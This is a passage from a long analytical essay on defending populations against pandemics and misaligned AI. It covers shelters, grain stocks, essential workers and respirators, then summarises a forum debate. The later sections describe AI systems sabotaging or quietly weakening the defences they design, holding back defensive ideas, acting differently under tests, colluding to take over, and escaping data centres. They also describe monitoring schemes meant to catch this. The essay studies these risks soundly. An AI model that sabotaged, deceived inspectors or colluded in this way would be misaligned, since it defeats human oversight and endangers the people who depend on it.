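where 0.0012 is the airflow in cubic metres per second. A car battery could run such a fan for about three days. But the fan can't stop for long. A Finnish shelter with 0.75 square metres of floor per person and a ceiling at 2.3 metres holds about 1.7 cubic metres of air for each of them. Without ventilation, carbon dioxide would reach 3%, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness, in about two and a half hours.

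Heat is another problem in a crowded shelter. Each person gives off about 100 watts, so fifty people heat a shelter as much as two or three electric heaters. In a hot summer, the shelter could become dangerous long before the food ran out.

Water is by far the heaviest supply. Six people would need 33 tonnes a year, so most shelters would need a well or a working water main. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of its crew's water, but recycling machines need spare parts and skilled repairs.

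### Food for a country and for the world

If each person needs 220 kg of grain a year, 340 million Americans would need 75 million tonnes. American farmers harvest more than 400 million tonnes a year, much of which goes to animal feed, exports and fuel. The United States could therefore set aside a year's basic food from less than a fifth of one harvest.

Feeding the world's 8.2 billion people for a year would take 1.8 billion tonnes of grain, about 60% of a global cereal harvest of roughly 3 billion tonnes. Storing a year's supply at the usual rate of use would take a whole harvest, because so much grain goes to animal feed and biofuel. The roughly 900 million tonnes now in storage would feed everyone for about six months if people ate all of it, but China holds around half.

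Saving an extra 5% of every harvest would build a year's supply of grain in 12 years. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $55 a person, or $450 billion worldwide, which is 0.4% of annual world economic output. Packaging, storage and delivery would add to this. People would also need beans, oil and vitamins, because a diet of grain alone can cause scurvy within a few months. Dry wheat keeps for decades in sealed containers, but oil goes rancid much sooner.

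Getting food to people is a bigger obstacle than paying for it. Somebody would have to mill the stored grain and drive it to families in sealed tents.

### Who has to keep working?

During COVID, American governments classed about 55 million workers as essential, though many of them did jobs that people could survive without. Andrew Snyder-Beattie's plan for biological defence cites estimates that protecting 12 to 45 million people would probably keep the country's infrastructure from collapsing, but it doesn't break down either figure.

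*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar range of 14 to 45 million workers. The upper estimate, based on a job-by-job assessment by Blueprint Biosecurity and Gryphon Scientific, includes all 11 million farm and food workers, all 17 million health workers, about 39% of other industrial workers, 38% of other service workers and 40% of the armed forces.

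The lower estimate assumes that restaurants and shops close and that workers deliver food to people's homes, which leaves 5.7 million food workers. It includes all water industry workers but only half of energy and telecoms workers. It counts just 3.3 million health workers, assuming that hospitals postpone all non-urgent care. Health care accounts for nearly half the gap between the two estimates.

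For simulations, Mulhall and his co-authors use a central figure of 27 million workers, the midpoint between these definitions. They plan for only three months and leave out many suppliers of parts and raw materials. A country whose people stayed indoors for a year would need more workers as pumps and lorries wore out. Delivery staffing looks especially thin in the lower estimate, which keeps about 790,000 workers in transport, warehousing and delivery, or one for every 430 Americans.

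Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the 27 million workers would need about 33 million reusable or powered respirators, allowing for some replacements. National, military and hospital stockpiles hold about 1.5 million. Adding every suitable mask in factories, shops and private workplaces raises the total to 7.1 million, about a fifth of what the workers need. The April 2026 version, *Developing Contingency Plans to Protect Vital Sectors in Extreme Pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2026), still finds the supply insufficient. The people who make and deliver more respirators need only about 270,000, so the existing stockpiles could at least protect them.

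Disposable masks wouldn't protect workers for long. The national stockpile had about 540 million N95s in 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. If 27 million workers each used one a day, the supply would last 20 days.

Besides respirators that filter exhaled air, Patel and colleagues recommend equipment that gives every vital workplace the equivalent of 2.5 air changes an hour. They assume an almost ideal public response, so real workers would probably need a larger margin.

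Then the workers go home. If 27 million of them lived at random among 340 million people in groups of six, the share of groups with at least one worker would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{27}{340}\right)^6 \approx 39\%$$

Nearly two in five sealed tents would have somebody going in and out every day, so housing workers together near their jobs would protect everyone else much better. During COVID, some crews at water plants, electricity companies and factories lived at work for about a month, sometimes with a second crew quarantined at home to replace them. But these were small groups, and many had volunteered. In 2022, workers at a Chinese iPhone factory with about 200,000 employees fled and later protested after managers tried to keep it running under lockdown.

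### If a tenth of them stop

Many workers might stay away even if they had masks. Columbia University researchers surveyed more than 1,100 hospital staff, police officers, firefighters and other essential workers around New York in 2008 and 2009. In a serious pandemic, 80% said they would be able to work and 65% said they would be willing, but fewer than half were both (Medical Xpress, 2010). Safety+Health's *Ready, willing and able?* reports that 12% would consider quitting or retiring instead.

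People don't always do what they say in surveys. Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues reported in *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations* that American health-related absence was only slightly higher than usual in March and April 2020, although it rose in some critical jobs. But COVID killed a small fraction of the people it infected, and Ebola, which is far deadlier, is a more worrying comparison. Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic, largely because people feared infection, even though relatively few caught the disease.

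Closing schools could cause a labour shortage even if no workers fell ill. *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) cites an estimate that closing American schools would reduce total working hours by about 10%, because parents would have to look after their children. Essential workers would therefore need childcare as well as masks to keep services running.

A country could probably survive losing a random tenth of its essential workers. Managers could postpone maintenance, lengthen shifts and move staff between sites. Patel and colleagues expect that critical services could cope without a small fraction of their workers. In their calculations, they aim to keep at least half of essential workers working, but they call that threshold arbitrary, so it isn't evidence that a country could keep running after losing half.

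The danger is that the loss won't be spread evenly. Suppose that a control room has crews of four and that a whole crew has to quarantine if one member is infected. If a tenth of operators catch the disease at random, the share of crews out of action is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

Power companies could run short of operators within weeks, because new ones need long training. American meat plants, where people work close together and shout over the machines, had a similar shortage in 2020. Meat processing fell by as much as 40%, while the nationwide shortage of farm labour was only 1.9%.

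Shortages also spread from one industry to another. Food depends on fertiliser, fertiliser on electricity, electricity on fuel, and fuel on transport. If each of these five fell to 90% of the output it could otherwise achieve, with no reserves and no way to prioritise the most important customers, food output would drop to about 59%. This is pessimistic, because a government could send scarce electricity to fertiliser plants before shopping centres. But *In and out of lockdown* (2021), which models the British economy during COVID, also treats lost labour as a shock that grows as it passes along supply chains.

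Standard forecasts of economic damage don't capture this danger well. OCIA's *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure*, an assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that a severe pandemic could cut output by up to 4.25% in its first year. It also names health care, emergency services, transport, water and electricity as the sectors most likely to suffer. Output could fall much further if one of these stopped, because every other industry depends on them.

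### Robots and remote control

By 2026 machines could do some of this work. The mining company Rio Tinto runs trucks and trains in north-western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and many waterworks run overnight with nobody on site.

These systems mostly replace drivers and people who watch gauges. Someone still has to repair a burst pipe, replace a transformer or clear a blocked pump in a flooded cellar. Robots handle such jobs badly because the work varies a great deal and often involves old equipment in awkward places. Remote operation also requires the network connections that operators would cut to keep out an AI hacker.

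Robots that could use ordinary tools would help more, but very few exist. Even if each of the roughly 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025 could do any essential job around the clock, which none can, together they would replace about 55,000 people working 40 hours a week, or 0.2% of the 27 million. Remote control could reduce crews in control rooms and mines in the next few years, but nearly all repair, nursing and food processing would still need people.

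### People who have lived sealed off

A handful of experiments show how people and equipment cope with long isolation:

| Place | People | Duration | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Siberia, 1972–73 | Up to 3 | 180 days | The crew needed dried meat from outside and stored much of their waste |
| Biosphere 2, Arizona, 1991–93 | 8 | 2 years | Oxygen fell, food ran short and the crew split into two factions |
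| Biosphere 2, second crew, 1994 | 7 | 6 months | A dispute over management helped end the mission early |
| Mars-500, Moscow, 2010–11 | 6 | 520 days | Several crew members slept badly, and one showed signs of depression in most weeks |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing, 2017–18 | 8, in alternating teams of 4 | 370 days (200 at most in one stay) | Unplanned power cuts |
| American missile submarine | About 155 | 77 days on a typical patrol | Food limits how long it can stay at sea |

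Biosphere 2 was the most ambitious attempt to use plants to supply both air and food. Its glass buildings covered 1.3 hectares and cost about $150 million, or $19 million for each of the first eight residents. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the bare concrete absorbed carbon dioxide that the plants could have turned back into oxygen. After 16 months, each breath contained as little oxygen as at an altitude of 4,000 metres, and the managers pumped in more. The residents grew about four-fifths of their food and lost a lot of weight.

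The Chinese team did better, and reported recycling about 98% of the materials the crew needed, although electricity and some food came from outside. A shelter that can draw in filtered air avoids the oxygen problem. Nuclear submarines avoid it too, because their reactors provide enough power to make oxygen and fresh water from seawater.

The social failures are harder to fix with engineering. In an experiment in Moscow in 1999–2000, two men had a bloody fight, a Canadian woman said the commander had kissed her against her will, and a Japanese participant left early. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues reported in 2004 that 5% of 313 people who stayed through the winter at two American Antarctic stations developed symptoms serious enough for a psychiatric diagnosis. The same rate across the US population would mean 17 million cases.

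Almost all of these people were healthy adults who had volunteered and passed tests. A whole population would include babies, prisoners, people with dementia and people who are afraid of someone they live with. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so if everyone lived in groups of six, about one group in 16 would have a birth each year.

Disease has also broken out at isolated Antarctic bases. In 1969, six of the twelve men at a British base caught colds after 17 weeks of complete isolation. Investigators never established where the virus came from. It might have survived on an object or persisted in one of the men, and in either case the 18-week estimate for an outbreak to die out may be too short. In December 2021, COVID infected at least 16 of the 25 people at Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station, despite vaccination and several tests on the way. Shelters that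 admit people after an outbreak starts would probably have the same difficulty keeping infection out, with less time for tests.

### Staying inside during COVID

COVID restrictions tested far larger and more typical populations. Melbourne spent 262 days under lockdown in 2020 and 2021, and most people followed the main rules most of the time. But they could still go out to shop and exercise.

People were worse at complete isolation. Louise Smith and colleagues (2021) found that only about 43% of people in Britain with COVID symptoms said they had fully isolated. Parents of young children and people short of money were less likely to comply. Surveys in England in early 2021 found that over 80% of people who had tested positive followed the rules. Clear information and practical help therefore matter, and fear of a much deadlier disease might matter more.

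Ordinary lockdowns can work with imperfect compliance, because each avoided contact slows the spread of disease. A lapse matters more in a sealed shelter surrounded by contamination. If each of six occupants had a 1% chance each week of going out without proper precautions, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 96%.

### Farming indoors

Stored food eventually runs out, but if the danger is a disease that spreads only between people, farmers can keep working outdoors, often far from one another. Their main difficulty is losing the industries that supply them. Mulhall and colleagues cite estimates that major crop yields would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year without industrial farming, not counting the effect of any labour shortages.

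If pathogens contaminated the fields or killed the crops, people would have to grow food under cover. Greenhouses use free sunlight but need a lot of land. Biosphere 2's farm covered about 2,000 square metres, which suggests that a full diet takes about 300 square metres per person. Feeding every American this way would take 100,000 square kilometres of greenhouses, roughly the area of Kentucky. Feeding the whole world would take almost 200 times the area of today's greenhouses, and all of it would need filtered air.

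Stacking crops under lamps saves land but consumes enormous amounts of electricity. A person's yearly food contains about 890 kWh of energy. Good lamps turn about two-thirds of their electricity into light, crops store perhaps 6% of that light, and people can eat about half of the plant. Only about 2% of the electricity ends up as food:

$$\frac{890}{0.02} \approx 44{,}500 \text{ kWh per person per year}$$

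That is more than 100 times the electricity in the shelter budget. Feeding all Americans this way would take about three and a half times the country's current electricity output, and feeding the world would take about twelve times the world's. That much growth would take nearly eight years from the point when AI could do the work, under Damon Binder's forecast for electricity in an automated economy.

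Bacteria that feed on hydrogen produce food more efficiently than crops grown under lamps. A factory splits water with electricity, feeds the hydrogen to the bacteria in a tank, and dries them into a protein-rich powder. Roughly a fifth of the electricity becomes food energy, ten times the share for the crops. The tanks are also easier to seal than fields. People couldn't live on the powder alone, because it contains too much protein and other substances that are harmful in large amounts. Companies make only small quantities of it today, so stored grain would have to feed people while production expanded.

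### Shelters that nobody uses

Some critics object that a bunker useful only in a catastrophe will be badly maintained, and that its owners will discover the faults when it is too late to fix them. Even low failure rates add up across many parts and years. Suppose a shelter has 20 vital parts, each with a 2% chance of failing unnoticed in a year. The chance that everything works is 67% after one year and 13% after five years without an inspection.

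The Sonnenberg motorway tunnel in Lucerne, Switzerland, was also meant to shelter 20,000 people. In a week-long exercise in 1987, staff could set up only a fraction of the beds, and one of the blast doors wouldn't close properly. The authorities later cut the shelter's capacity to 2,000.

Governments also tire of paying for things they don't use. In 2006 California decided to spend more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks for a pandemic. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it cut the $5.8 million a year for their upkeep, and much of the equipment was gone by the time COVID arrived.

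The critics propose building shelters that people use every day, perhaps as part of an underground town with workshops, farms and schools. That would reveal many faults early, but a town costs far more than a basement. Finland has a cheaper version, with public shelters that serve as car parks, sports halls and swimming pools. Daily use keeps the lights and drains working, but only a long trial with people inside could show whether a room can stay sealed for a year.

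Masks fit this approach better than bunkers. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that American private workplaces have about 4.8 million reusable respirators, roughly 17 times the approximately 279,000 in the national stockpile. Workers there already know how to put them on, and employers replace worn parts because they need the masks for ordinary jobs. If a government helped more factories, farms and hospitals switch to reusable masks, it would gain a reserve that people test every day by using it.

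## Would an attacker find another way in, and who would control the defences?

Even if a country gave everyone a mask, a shelter place and a year's food, an attacker might find another way to harm them. Chris Leong raised this problem in his forum exchange with Gerald Monroe. He could think of a possible answer to most single attacks. Suits might stop a pathogen, an unhackable computer system might stop hackers, and an AI that monitored all communications might notice manipulation. But a defender has to block every kind of attack, and Leong was fairly sure that at least one defence would turn out to be weak.

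Monroe relied on retaliation to deter anyone from exploiting a weak spot. Earlier in *Israeli Prime Minister, Musk and Tegmark on AI Safety*, he pointed out that Israel needs AI to hold off hostile neighbours and doesn't have to beat a superpower. How many routes a defender must close depends on how many its likely attackers can use.

### Adding up the routes

Suppose there are ten ways to attack a country and its defences stop 95% of attempts on each. If an attacker tries all ten, and success on one route doesn't depend on the others, the chance that at least one attempt works is

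$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

One bad defence can matter more than nine good ones. If nine routes each give the attacker a 1% chance of success and a tenth gives 50%, the attacker's overall chance is 54%. Cutting the risk on each of the nine routes tenfold lowers that only to 50%, while halving the risk on the tenth lowers it to 31%. A country with excellent bunkers but no way to detect a new pathogen would therefore gain little from strengthening the bunkers.

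These totals overstate the chance of success for an attacker who can't try everything. A small group that can make only one attempt has a 5% chance in the first example, and a failed attempt warns the defenders. But many groups may try over the years. If a hundred groups each had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%.

The sum also assumes that the routes are independent. Ten defences might all depend on whether the defenders' AI is better than the attacker's, so they could all hold or all fail together. The total risk would then be 5% instead of 40%. But failing together makes protection worse when defences protect the same person in layers, such as interceptors and a shelter, because the second layer then adds nothing.

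An attacker who wants to defeat every region of the world at once has the opposite problem. It now needs every attack to succeed. With 50 regions, the chances are:

| Chance of defeating one region | If regions fail separately | If all share the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 61% | 99% |

Regions that look separate may have the same flaw because they buy from the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Most of these organisations were otherwise unconnected.

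### Persuading people not to defend themselves

The easiest way for an attacker to defeat a bunker may be to persuade people not to build it. Vitalik Buterin considers an AI that convinces enough people that they don't need defences against it, and that anyone who tries to develop them is a criminal. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the LessWrong forum, with his own comments, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. One commenter, Viliam, suggested that an AI could make preparing for disasters look low-status and distract people with culture wars or new entertainment.

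An attacker with a pathogen would only have to persuade a minority to refuse protection. In late 2021, about one American adult in seven told pollsters they would definitely refuse a COVID vaccine. In the earlier example of a very contagious disease, air filters and quarantine failed to prevent 5% of transmission, and each case still infected about 1.5 other people. If they failed to prevent 14%, or about one in seven transmissions, each case would infect about 2.8.

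Buterin proposes a more fragmented Internet, so that no single system can control what everyone reads, and an AI on each person's own device that is loyal to that person and checks what they see. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that scans messages for scams and rumours. He hopes people could resist a brilliant persuader with the help of an AI analyst only slightly less capable. He admits that it would be very hard to give everybody one quickly, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and some company staff had them.

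Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, doubted that such tools would arrive in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions some develop while using chatbots, or done so before the problem appeared. The difficulty may lie more in deploying such an AI than in building it. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, about 2,200 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

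The same ability can also mislead people. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported tests of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These experiments measured opinions after short conversations. Persuading a government to abandon its defences would take much longer and meet organised opposition, but an AI that advised ministers would have many more conversations in which to try.

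Kokotajlo objects that there may be nobody to supply Buterin's loyal analyst. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has no trustworthy rival close behind it. Its Chinese competitor has a comparable AI, but it also works against its makers, and American leaders would have no reason to trust it anyway. Leong's idea of an AI that monitors all communications has a different weakness, because whoever controlled that AI could decide what everyone was allowed to hear. Buterin wants to prevent anyone from having that kind of power.

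### Changing the climate

Shelters take in outside air, and their occupants eventually have to get most of their food from outdoors. A HEPA filter removes particles but not gases. A gas filter can absorb some poisons, but it can't cool the air or replace missing oxygen. A change in the climate or atmosphere could therefore harm people even in shelters that keep out every drone and microbe.

Food would probably run short first. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 put enough haze into the upper atmosphere to cool the world by roughly half a degree, and harvests failed in parts of Europe and North America the following summer. A state or an AI with a great deal of industry might change the climate deliberately, but a small group with a rented laboratory could not. RAND has studied deliberate climate change as an extinction risk.

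An AI might also heat the planet without intending to attack anyone. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is about 0.04 watts per square metre. If energy use doubled every year and came from nuclear or fusion power, the extra heat after six years would be

$$0.04 \times 2^6 \approx 2.6 \text{ watts per square metre}$$

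Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts of heat per square metre. After ten years of doubling, industry alone would give off about 40 watts per square metre, more than ten times as much. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight, but dark panels on ice absorb light that the ice would have reflected. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 spreads factories and solar panels across the prairies and icecaps before it attacks anyone.

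People could see this danger coming for years, unlike a pathogen that spreads unnoticed. The best protection would be to limit the factories, which people can do only if they still control them.

### How far behind is the second-strongest AI?

Buterin's case for defence relies on the second-strongest AI to put filters and sensors in buildings, so it depends on how far ahead the strongest AI is.

For now, competitors are fairly close to Claude Mythos. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that companies were soon using Chinese models that have similar capabilities and that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Such models help defenders who don't want to depend on one American company, but they also help attackers, who can modify them more easily.

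Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI of similar ability could prepare for any particular attack, including a biological one. He also thinks real events would be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single strike. But he fears that once AI is improving itself, a six-month lead would be too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, though at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. He expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months.

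Tom Davidson, one of the authors of *The Industrial Explosion*, replied that a six-month delay seems fine if both building defences and taking over the world require years of physical construction. The value of a six-month lead in industry depends on how quickly output doubles:

| Doubling time | Leader's output compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

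Davidson is right about the first two rows. An AI with 1.4 times its rival's output can't easily overwhelm a well-prepared defence. The third row depends on production methods that may need decades of further engineering.

A six-month delay in understanding how an attacker could get around physical defences could be much more dangerous than a six-month delay in building them. Buterin quotes a figure of 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do about 1,200 years of human thinking in six months. Kokotajlo worries that whoever was ahead would use such an advantage to find a strategy the defenders had missed, or a way to sabotage their countermeasures.

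The leader might also prevent a second-strongest AI from existing. Kokotajlo imagines that during 2028 the leading companies buy, partner with or crush their competitors. Davidson concludes that governments should avoid merging AI development into one project, since a world where only one company solves alignment is safer if that company is still independent. Buterin similarly argues that defence is unrealistic mainly in worlds where one developer gets far ahead. He wants technology to spread widely enough to prevent this, but he does not say that anyone should speed up the most advanced AI to do so.

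### Who would run the defences locally?

Buterin's three preconditions were that a hostile AI can't hack every defence at once, hasn't talked people out of defending themselves and doesn't control local security forces. He thinks those forces could end up under either local or central control. Some countries have a national police force with a strong central command, while others have many local forces. If AI forces governments to rebuild physical security quickly, they will have to choose again. They could all rely on one contractor (his example is the American data company Palantir) or combine locally developed systems with open-source software. RAND also thinks individuals, companies, towns and states can usefully prepare for AI risks, and compares this work with civil defence and preparations for terrorism after 2001.

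Local control makes it harder for one AI to disable every defence, but it can leave some towns poorly protected. That may be acceptable against drones, because a poorly defended town doesn't make its neighbours easier to bomb. It is more dangerous with pathogens, because people can catch a disease in the town with the worst filters and carry it to the others. A sensible compromise would be to set a common minimum standard and have regions meet it with equipment from different suppliers.

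Buterin calls his approach "armor the sheep", meaning that society should make people harder to harm instead of watching everybody to catch attackers. He fears that a powerful AI could take over any surveillance system built to hunt for threats. Kokotajlo answers that some threats have to be hunted down, just as police look for murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, and that it matters most to keep the strongest AIs at any given time aligned, while weaker misaligned ones may be tolerable.

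Local defences also can't win a war alone. Kokotajlo gives the example of France, which might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers but would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones made in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another AI risk researcher, doubts that even American police forces with their own AI could resist the American military. He suggests that different companies could supply AI to different military units, so that no single system commanded them all.

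Kokotajlo agrees that such precautions are possible but doesn't expect them. They would slow the United States in its race with China, and in the scenario the government has already decided that OpenBrain's AI is safe. The AI would also be better at politics than the people arguing for the precautions.

### Defences built badly on purpose

If AI-run industry makes the shelters, the AI that people want protection from may have designed them. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, thinks Buterin overlooks this. In the scenario, all the best AIs work together, so they could fail to produce any defensive technology that seriously threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it.

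Sabotage of this kind has gone unnoticed for decades, even without AI. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged many of the machines so their codebreakers could read the messages. Although the customers had experts and strong reasons to check, many kept buying.

Simple equipment is easier to inspect. Suppose an AI-run factory makes a million filters and 1% of them are faulty. Inspectors who test 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad filter:

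$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

Testing a shelter's ventilation reveals a fault if the fault is present during the test and the instruments are accurate. But software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced pollution during official emissions tests and allowed much more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Shelter inspectors would have to test ventilation at unexpected times, with equipment that the shelter's computer couldn't detect or control.

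People can avoid part of the problem by buying simple defences early. An AI in 2030 can't redesign a stockpiled mask made in 2026, and a fan with a hand crank needs no software updates. These defences won't stop every attack, but their safety doesn't depend on trusting a later AI.

It is harder to notice that an AI has failed to suggest something. Davidson proposes asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts separately write their own list. If the experts' list included a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. The company could then train it to stop, ideally in a way that made it more honest in other work too.

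Honest lists also differ, though. Suppose two trustworthy groups, each listing 50 projects, would normally agree on 30. An honest AI's list would lack 20 of the experts' ideas, and a dishonest AI that left out one more would lack 21. The missing idea would be good evidence of dishonesty only if the experts had agreed beforehand that it was essential. The method also can't detect the omission of a defence that the experts hadn't thought of.

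Kokotajlo thinks an AI could avoid suspicion by energetically funding many defensive projects but not the few that would stop it. He compares this with OpenAI, whose leaders he thinks would be doing much more to reform its governance if they really cared about preventing concentrations of power. People disagree about what OpenAI should do, so its failure to do more hasn't led them to agree that it is acting in bad faith.

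Finnveden objected that OpenBrain's staff have far more influence over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. A closer comparison would be the US government and most of civil society jointly pressuring the company, which would probably have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI. He had imagined that its leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees were worried.

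Davidson also admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort, and that it was unclear how much the comparison would help. His proposal is still worth adopting because it takes few resources and makes some kinds of sabotage riskier. It works best before anyone relies on the AI, while human experts can still judge its work.

### Would several AIs work together?

Having AIs from different companies check one another might avoid the need to trust any single one, but Finnveden thinks that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably cooperate to overthrow people and divide the spoils. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal that produces a new AI called Consensus-1.

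The commenter GideonF found this less obvious, because an AI might prefer helping people defeat its two rivals in return for 80% of future resources to splitting everything three ways. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they could neither enforce it nor check that the AI would keep its side. Any tools it gave them for checking could contain hidden flaws.

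Davidson noted that a single AI could ruin the plot by informing on the others. He thinks people also have an advantage in making deals, because they can use courts and laws that they intend to keep in place. AIs that are planning to break the law and seize power have less reason to believe one another's promises. An informer might not need a large share of the universe in return, if extra resources become less valuable to it once it has enough.

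The chance that at least one AI reveals the plot depends on how similar the AIs are. If each has an independent 10% chance of telling people, five AIs will all keep the secret 59% of the time, and twenty will do so only 12% of the time. But Demski points out that companies train their AIs with similar methods and data, and that one AI can learn to behave like another from text the other has produced. If all twenty would make the same choice, the plot would stay secret 90% of the time.

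Finnveden supports offering deals to AIs but doesn't think this would reliably prevent a takeover. People may refuse to offer enough, and may be unable to tell which of several superhuman AIs is telling the truth. Davidson hopes some evidence would be simple enough for people to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its data centre. He accepts that superintelligent AIs would eventually be good at making useful deals and that people might not be.

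### Small groups, states and AI systems

Small groups don't usually build their victims' defences, so the arguments about sabotage barely apply to them. Buterin's argument about the second-strongest AI works well here, because governments and companies would normally have better AI and far more factories than a terrorist group. The danger comes from the number of groups and from weapons that need little industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for such groups to cause a catastrophe. A country facing them should concentrate on the routes that a poor attacker can use, mainly pathogens and hacking, before it prepares for attacks that change the climate.

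States can try many routes at once and can sabotage equipment before delivery. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives hidden in thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought. A government should therefore worry about where its filters and controllers come from, even if its own AI is loyal. Persuasion is also a realistic route, since governments already run propaganda campaigns abroad. If the attacking state has only slightly better AI, Davidson's point about slow construction favours the defender.

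How well defences would work against an AI acting alone depends on the AI's position. One that hides on rented servers may be much weaker than the AIs defending against it, although some of those could be copies of the same model. Consensus-1, by contrast, has the trust of governments and no honest rival, so all three of Buterin's preconditions fail or come close to failing. Better-designed shelters can't do much about that. People would need to prevent such a concentration of power before they depended on it.

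Some think a warning would give them the chance. In *shanzson AI 2027 timeline*, shanzson expects at least one event during the race to reveal how dangerous misaligned AI is and lead to heavy regulation, almost a ban. Such a warning would help if the first attack came from a weak or impatient AI, but Consensus-1 attacks only when it no longer expects effective resistance.

### Drexler's case for defence on a huge scale

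Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a broader case for defence before the LessWrong debate. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) argues that even an expensive defence could be enough if rival powers agreed to build far more defences than weapons and could check that both did so. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a technology favours attack or defence, because the question assumes that attackers and defenders deploy similar amounts.

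The earlier estimates for drones and shelters slightly favoured the attacker at equal spending. By the same estimates, if each side verifiably spent ten times as much on shelters as on drones, each could shelter eight people for every one the other could reach. According to a commenter in *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, Drexler similarly thinks that every kind of attack has some ratio of offensive to defensive costs, and that better verification could make it easier for states to build up either offence or defence alone.

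Drexler expects AI to help design the defences, inspect supply chains and work out agreements that protect each country's secrets. He thinks states could make the change in years, perhaps even months. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he assigns made-up values to the choices facing two great powers. Both gain 95 if they cooperate on defence, while in a race for dominance the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. If p is a state's chance of winning the race, racing is better only if

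$$100p - 100(1-p) > 95$$

so the state must be more than 97.5% sure of victory. The numbers are only illustrations, but they explain why uncertainty about AI might make cooperation attractive. Drexler sees three obstacles: leaders may not realise that stable defence is possible, military institutions are used to planning for victory, and each side may fear that the other will cheat.

Verification would be easier for some weapons than others. Inspectors can count large factories, although a plant that makes delivery drones could switch to armed ones. A laboratory that makes a pathogen can be small. Drexler suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, worldwide. He claims that "advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", but recognises that monitoring on this scale could be dystopian. Buterin fears that an AI could turn this kind of central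 system against people.

Drexler's proposal applies best to states, because they can sign agreements and have a lot to lose. It doesn't answer Kokotajlo and Demski, because he assumes that people can direct AI to do what they want. He does argue that the AIs needn't all be trustworthy if people use several with different biases to check one another. That helps if the AIs have different faults, but much less if they secretly cooperate.

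### Plan A

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since described a way to establish trust before AI gets so much power. Its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to monitor AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that the two governments would first track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. In the mid-2030s they would stop making AIs more capable once the AIs matched the best human experts. The AIs would then spend about a decade working on alignment and other problems. Guards would search people for USB drives, and the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying an AI out over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and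 countries would watch everything the AIs did and report suspicious behaviour to people.

Davidson's comparison with human experts fits this plan better, because the AIs would be close enough to human ability for people to check much of their work. The countries would confine AI-assisted growth to economic zones that all of them monitored. Factories there could make filters and shelters while inspectors looked for weapons. But Alexander says the controls wouldn't work on a true superintelligence, and AIs that watch one another could still cooperate in secret. The plan also requires the United States to make consistently good decisions and China to agree to them.

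Plan A would still leave a lot of industry for building defences. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would roughly double every year despite the slowdown. By the earlier estimate, making shelter places for the whole world at that growth rate would take about nine years, nearly all of the extra decade the agreement is meant to provide.

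## Is protection worth having if it saves only some people?

Supporters of shelters give two reasons for building them even if many people would still die. The survivors could rebuild, so humanity wouldn't go extinct, and an attacker who expected people to survive might never attack.

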